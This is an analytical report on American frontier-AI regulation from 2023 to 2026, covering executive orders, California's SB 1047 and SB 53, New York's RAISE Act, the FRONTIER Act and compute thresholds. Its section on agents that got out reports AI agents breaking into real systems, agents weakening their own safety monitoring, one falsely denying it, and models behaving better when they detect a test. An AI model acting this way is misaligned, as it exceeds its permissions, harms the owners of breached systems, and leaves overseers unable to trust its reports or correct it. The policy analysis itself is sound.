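From 2023 to 2026, American politicians moved unevenly toward the kind of rule the EU adopted last, one that covers the most capable models however people use them. President Trump revoked the first such rule, and California's governor vetoed the second. A year later the governor signed a milder law, and in 2026 members of Congress borrowed much of its wording.

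### An order revoked and a bill vetoed

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report how they were training it, how they protected its weights from theft and what their safety tests had found. For models that learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. No publicly known model had crossed 10^26 at the time, so the order was aimed at future models.

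Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finished it, so the reporting duty ended without a vote in Congress. The guidance on hiring software soon ended the same way.

California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers who didn't. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

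Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for two main reasons. He objected that its strict standards would apply to a large model's most basic functions as well as its most dangerous ones, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as harmful as large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

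A legislature could fully answer the first objection only by regulating uses instead of models, but it could answer the second by finding a better measure of danger. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year later, and it does neither. It applies to models regardless of their use and keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations. But it requires much less of companies, which suggests that the burden mattered to Newsom at least as much as his two stated principles.

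### What California and New York require

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers any "frontier developer" that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has started to. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as large and has extra duties. The main requirements are:

- A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it.
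- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A large one must include a summary of its risk assessments.
- Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.
- Large developers must also tell that office about catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
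- Developers may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and no official can stop a release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains this approach as a response to two risks. Governments that regulate too early may lock in bad policies, and those that wait may leave people exposed. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence, which officials can check. People who think the catastrophic risks are exaggerated can support this as readily as people who fear them, because both groups expect the evidence to prove them right.

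New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring most of it into line with California's law, which meant dropping that ban. The final version requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois legislators passed a frontier model bill in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

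So the text that spread was the one requiring disclosure. The governors of California and New York rejected the two provisions that depended on a judgment about how much risk is too much: SB 1047's duty of care and New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### Models that hack, and agents that got out

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, models that could carry out a serious cyberattack were still only predicted. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network run by Britain's AI Security Institute. By December 1 two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every run they completed, as the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Nobody was defending that network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access, but GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attempt cost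 only $168.

Agents also broke into real systems, including those of Hugging Face and the three organizations that Anthropic's models hacked during testing. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

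It is hard to say which American agency should handle such a case. Sectoral regulators act when a product, a customer or a decision falls within their field, and an agent that escapes during a test may involve none of these. The Australian portal held health data, but no medical device failed, no bank lost money through a bad model, and no employer rejected an applicant. The federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have intended these break-ins.

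Even SB 53 covers these incidents poorly. Developers must report loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury. A breach that exposed thousands of records but injured nobody would probably not count, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

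### Washington in 2026, from June to December

In June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show new models to the government for up to 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose their break-ins until July, so models' growing skill at hacking is a likelier cause of the order than the escapes. The order asks for more than Biden's, which required companies to send in reports, but companies may refuse.

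The administration finished the framework for this voluntary testing in August and has not published it. Keeping some of it secret makes sense, because a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could be useful to an attacker. But outsiders can't tell which abilities the government tests for or what result would lead it to object. States and later administrations therefore can't learn from the framework the way hospital committees could learn from the National Commission's published reasoning.

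On June 4, two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released their own discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have codified existing federal programs (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

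On July 23 the two introduced a narrower bill drawn from that draft, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) classifies developers by compute, earnings and AI spending. Every developer it covers must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

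Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor with no financial interest in the company to check every year that they had. A company with a weak plan could pass this audit, because the auditor would check only whether the company had followed its plan. Very large developers would face a review by an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, which would assess whether the plan and the safeguards were adequate.

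The bill also barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Reuters' account of talks on stronger rules among the Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge that decision in federal court, and it would override state AI laws. The senators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and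 who should run the tests. They had published no text by September 14, and another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was an outline, so it is hard to tell what either would require of a particular model.

The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, which was to ban recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI).

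The Federal Trade Commission could act without a new law, and in mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the Commission sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The Commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Under Section 5 it can ask whether a company's promises about safety were true without deciding how safe a model should be. But it would be harder to use Section 5 against a company that promised little and let an agent escape, because the Commission would have to show an unfair injury to consumers.

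In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that switched to floor preemption, leaving stricter state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the change as a setback for the technology companies that want a single national standard. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. The election probably strengthened Trahan's position, and other members had reason to avoid another fight with the coalition that had defeated a ban on state AI laws by 99 to 1 in 2025.

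| Measure | What it does or would do | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Developers report on models above 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | Duty of care, shutdown ability | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published frameworks, incident reports | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline | Takes effect in January 2027 |
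| Trump's order, June 2026 | Developers may show models to the government | In effect, with an unpublished testing framework |
| FTC subpoenas | Documents and testimony from developers | Inquiry under way, no case announced |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, outside assessment, a federal floor | Not passed, under revision |
| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block models | Not passed |
| Superintelligence ban | Outlaws some systems, pauses development | Not passed |

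Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### A theory of harm or a list of fears

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53's closely, so a Republican from California and a Democrat from Massachusetts adopted the work of a Democratic state legislature. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

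- by giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The first entry in SB 53's list does not mention cyber weapons. The sponsors of the federal bill added them in the summer of 2026, when the danger had become much easier to picture.

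The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting this list. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte mentions protecting Americans from catastrophe, giving developers clear rules and keeping the United States ahead in AI. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stresses that the bill leaves most developers alone. In the Senate talks, Cruz has spoken of biological and nuclear threats, while Klobuchar wants government experts to test the models. A person could accept the first entry because they fear terrorists and the third because they fear the AI itself, without ever discussing the difference.

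The laws share one idea of medium generality, that this kind of law is for harm that is sudden and very large. A hiring model that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not be covered, because nobody dies and no property is lost. Neither would a companion chatbot that contributed to many suicides one at a time, because the deaths would not be a single incident. The EU's Code of Practice makes companies assess large-scale manipulation, but the American list omits it, and such harms remain with the states and the courts.

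The federal bill also contains something close to a general standard. A verification organization must judge whether a developer has reduced risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each of them is. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 people, and that doctors using it save 100 lives a year. The expected loss is

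0.001 × 10,000 = 10 lives a year,

so the benefits are ten times larger and the model passes.

People who agreed on the list could still reject this result. Someone worried about terrorism may accept the arithmetic but dispute the 1 in 1,000 figure. Someone who fears losing control of AI may answer that the worst outcome is everyone's death, not 10,000 deaths, and that no plausible benefit outweighs even a small chance of that. Others would refuse to trade the lives of people who never used the model for the lives of patients who did. Congress would be leaving the verification organizations to settle these disagreements, much as the EU left its standards committees to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means. Licensing would help by forcing each organization to set out its methods in advance, but two licensed organizations could still reach opposite verdicts on similar models.

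The Senate draft would expose the disagreement sooner, because an official who blocks a model would have to give a reason that stands up in court. After an escape like the one in July, a misuse theorist might let the company release the model once it had fixed its test environment. Someone who thinks the escape shows what the model is inclined to do would want it held back.

Self-improving AI could become the next case on which these groups agree. Ziosi writes that California will have to respond to it, Kaplan thinks developers must avoid it unless people oversee it, and Casar wants to prohibit it. None of the three entries on the FRONTIER Act's list mentions it, though a model that improved itself could end up evading control. Casar's ban and Kaplan's oversight condition would also apply differently to a laboratory whose agents did most of the research while a few people checked their work.

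### Testing the 10^26 line

The threshold of 10^26 training operations has outlasted the executive order that introduced it. Biden chose it, California lawmakers kept it after a veto, and Obernolte put it in a Republican-sponsored bill 18 months after Trump revoked Biden's order. Its appeal is that it doesn't depend on a particular theory of harm. Someone who fears bioterrorism and someone who fears runaway AI can both support it if they expect the worst dangers to come from the largest models.

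Kaplan disclosed on December 4 that most of the year's Claude models fell below the threshold, many of them considerably, which undermines that expectation. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. The FRONTIER Act also counts reinforcement learning, but because these totals already include it, that does not bring the models over the threshold.

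But "most" allows for exceptions, and in the same discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov replies that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold still applies to Anthropic, because both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover a company that has trained even one model above it.

It would not cover all of the company's strong models, though. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer's framework to cover each of its "frontier models", and a model below the threshold isn't one. The definition of a critical safety incident also refers to frontier models. Suppose Anthropic has one model at 2 × 10^26 and another at 6 × 10^25, and an agent running on the second escapes and breaks into a hospital's network. Under the text introduced in July, Anthropic would have to report the escape as a loss of control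 only if the agent had been running on the first model. The company might well report it anyway, as it disclosed the summer's incidents, but a law is supposed to cover companies that wouldn't.

The other difficulty is that the line moves only one way. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce Department officials increase the threshold and gives them no power to reduce it. Yet it tells them to set the line where it captures the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in the efficiency of algorithms. Those advances push the right answer downward. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take

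10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

in late 2026. An official who reached that conclusion would have to leave the line where it was. The drafters were probably thinking of the opposite error, in which ordinary companies drift over a fixed line as computing gets cheaper.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, makes that argument about a lower threshold. In October he criticized a bill circulating in Congress, which he attributed to Anthropic, because its 10^25 line would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, show that this estimate is too high for most Claude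 models, though it may be right for other companies' largest ones. Sacks has a better point about startups, because a 10^25 line on its own would reach more of them every year. Combined with the FRONTIER Act's test of $1 billion in spending, it would reach very few.

Measuring something other than compute is difficult. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied with data showing that pretraining loss can miss differences in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarizes the data. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining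 loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but also a much lower score, 137 against 149. Comparisons between companies are rough, because they measure loss on different text and the evaluations used different settings. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own alignment risks.

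Anthropic instead proposes combining measures of what the finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI it already does. Outside evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. These measures relate much more directly to the dangers people worry about, but they lack the neutrality that made the 10^26 threshold easy to accept. Legislators would have to choose which abilities to test and what score triggers a duty. For hacking, they could start from simulated networks like the British institute's. For evading control, they would have little basis for either choice, especially as a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test.

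Congress could also drop the compute test and rely on the spending test, which is just as neutral and which Anthropic would have met however little compute its models took. It would then need another way to decide which of a company's models the duties cover. If they covered every model, they would include a small one that only sorts email, and Newsom's complaint about regulating "the most basic functions" would apply again.
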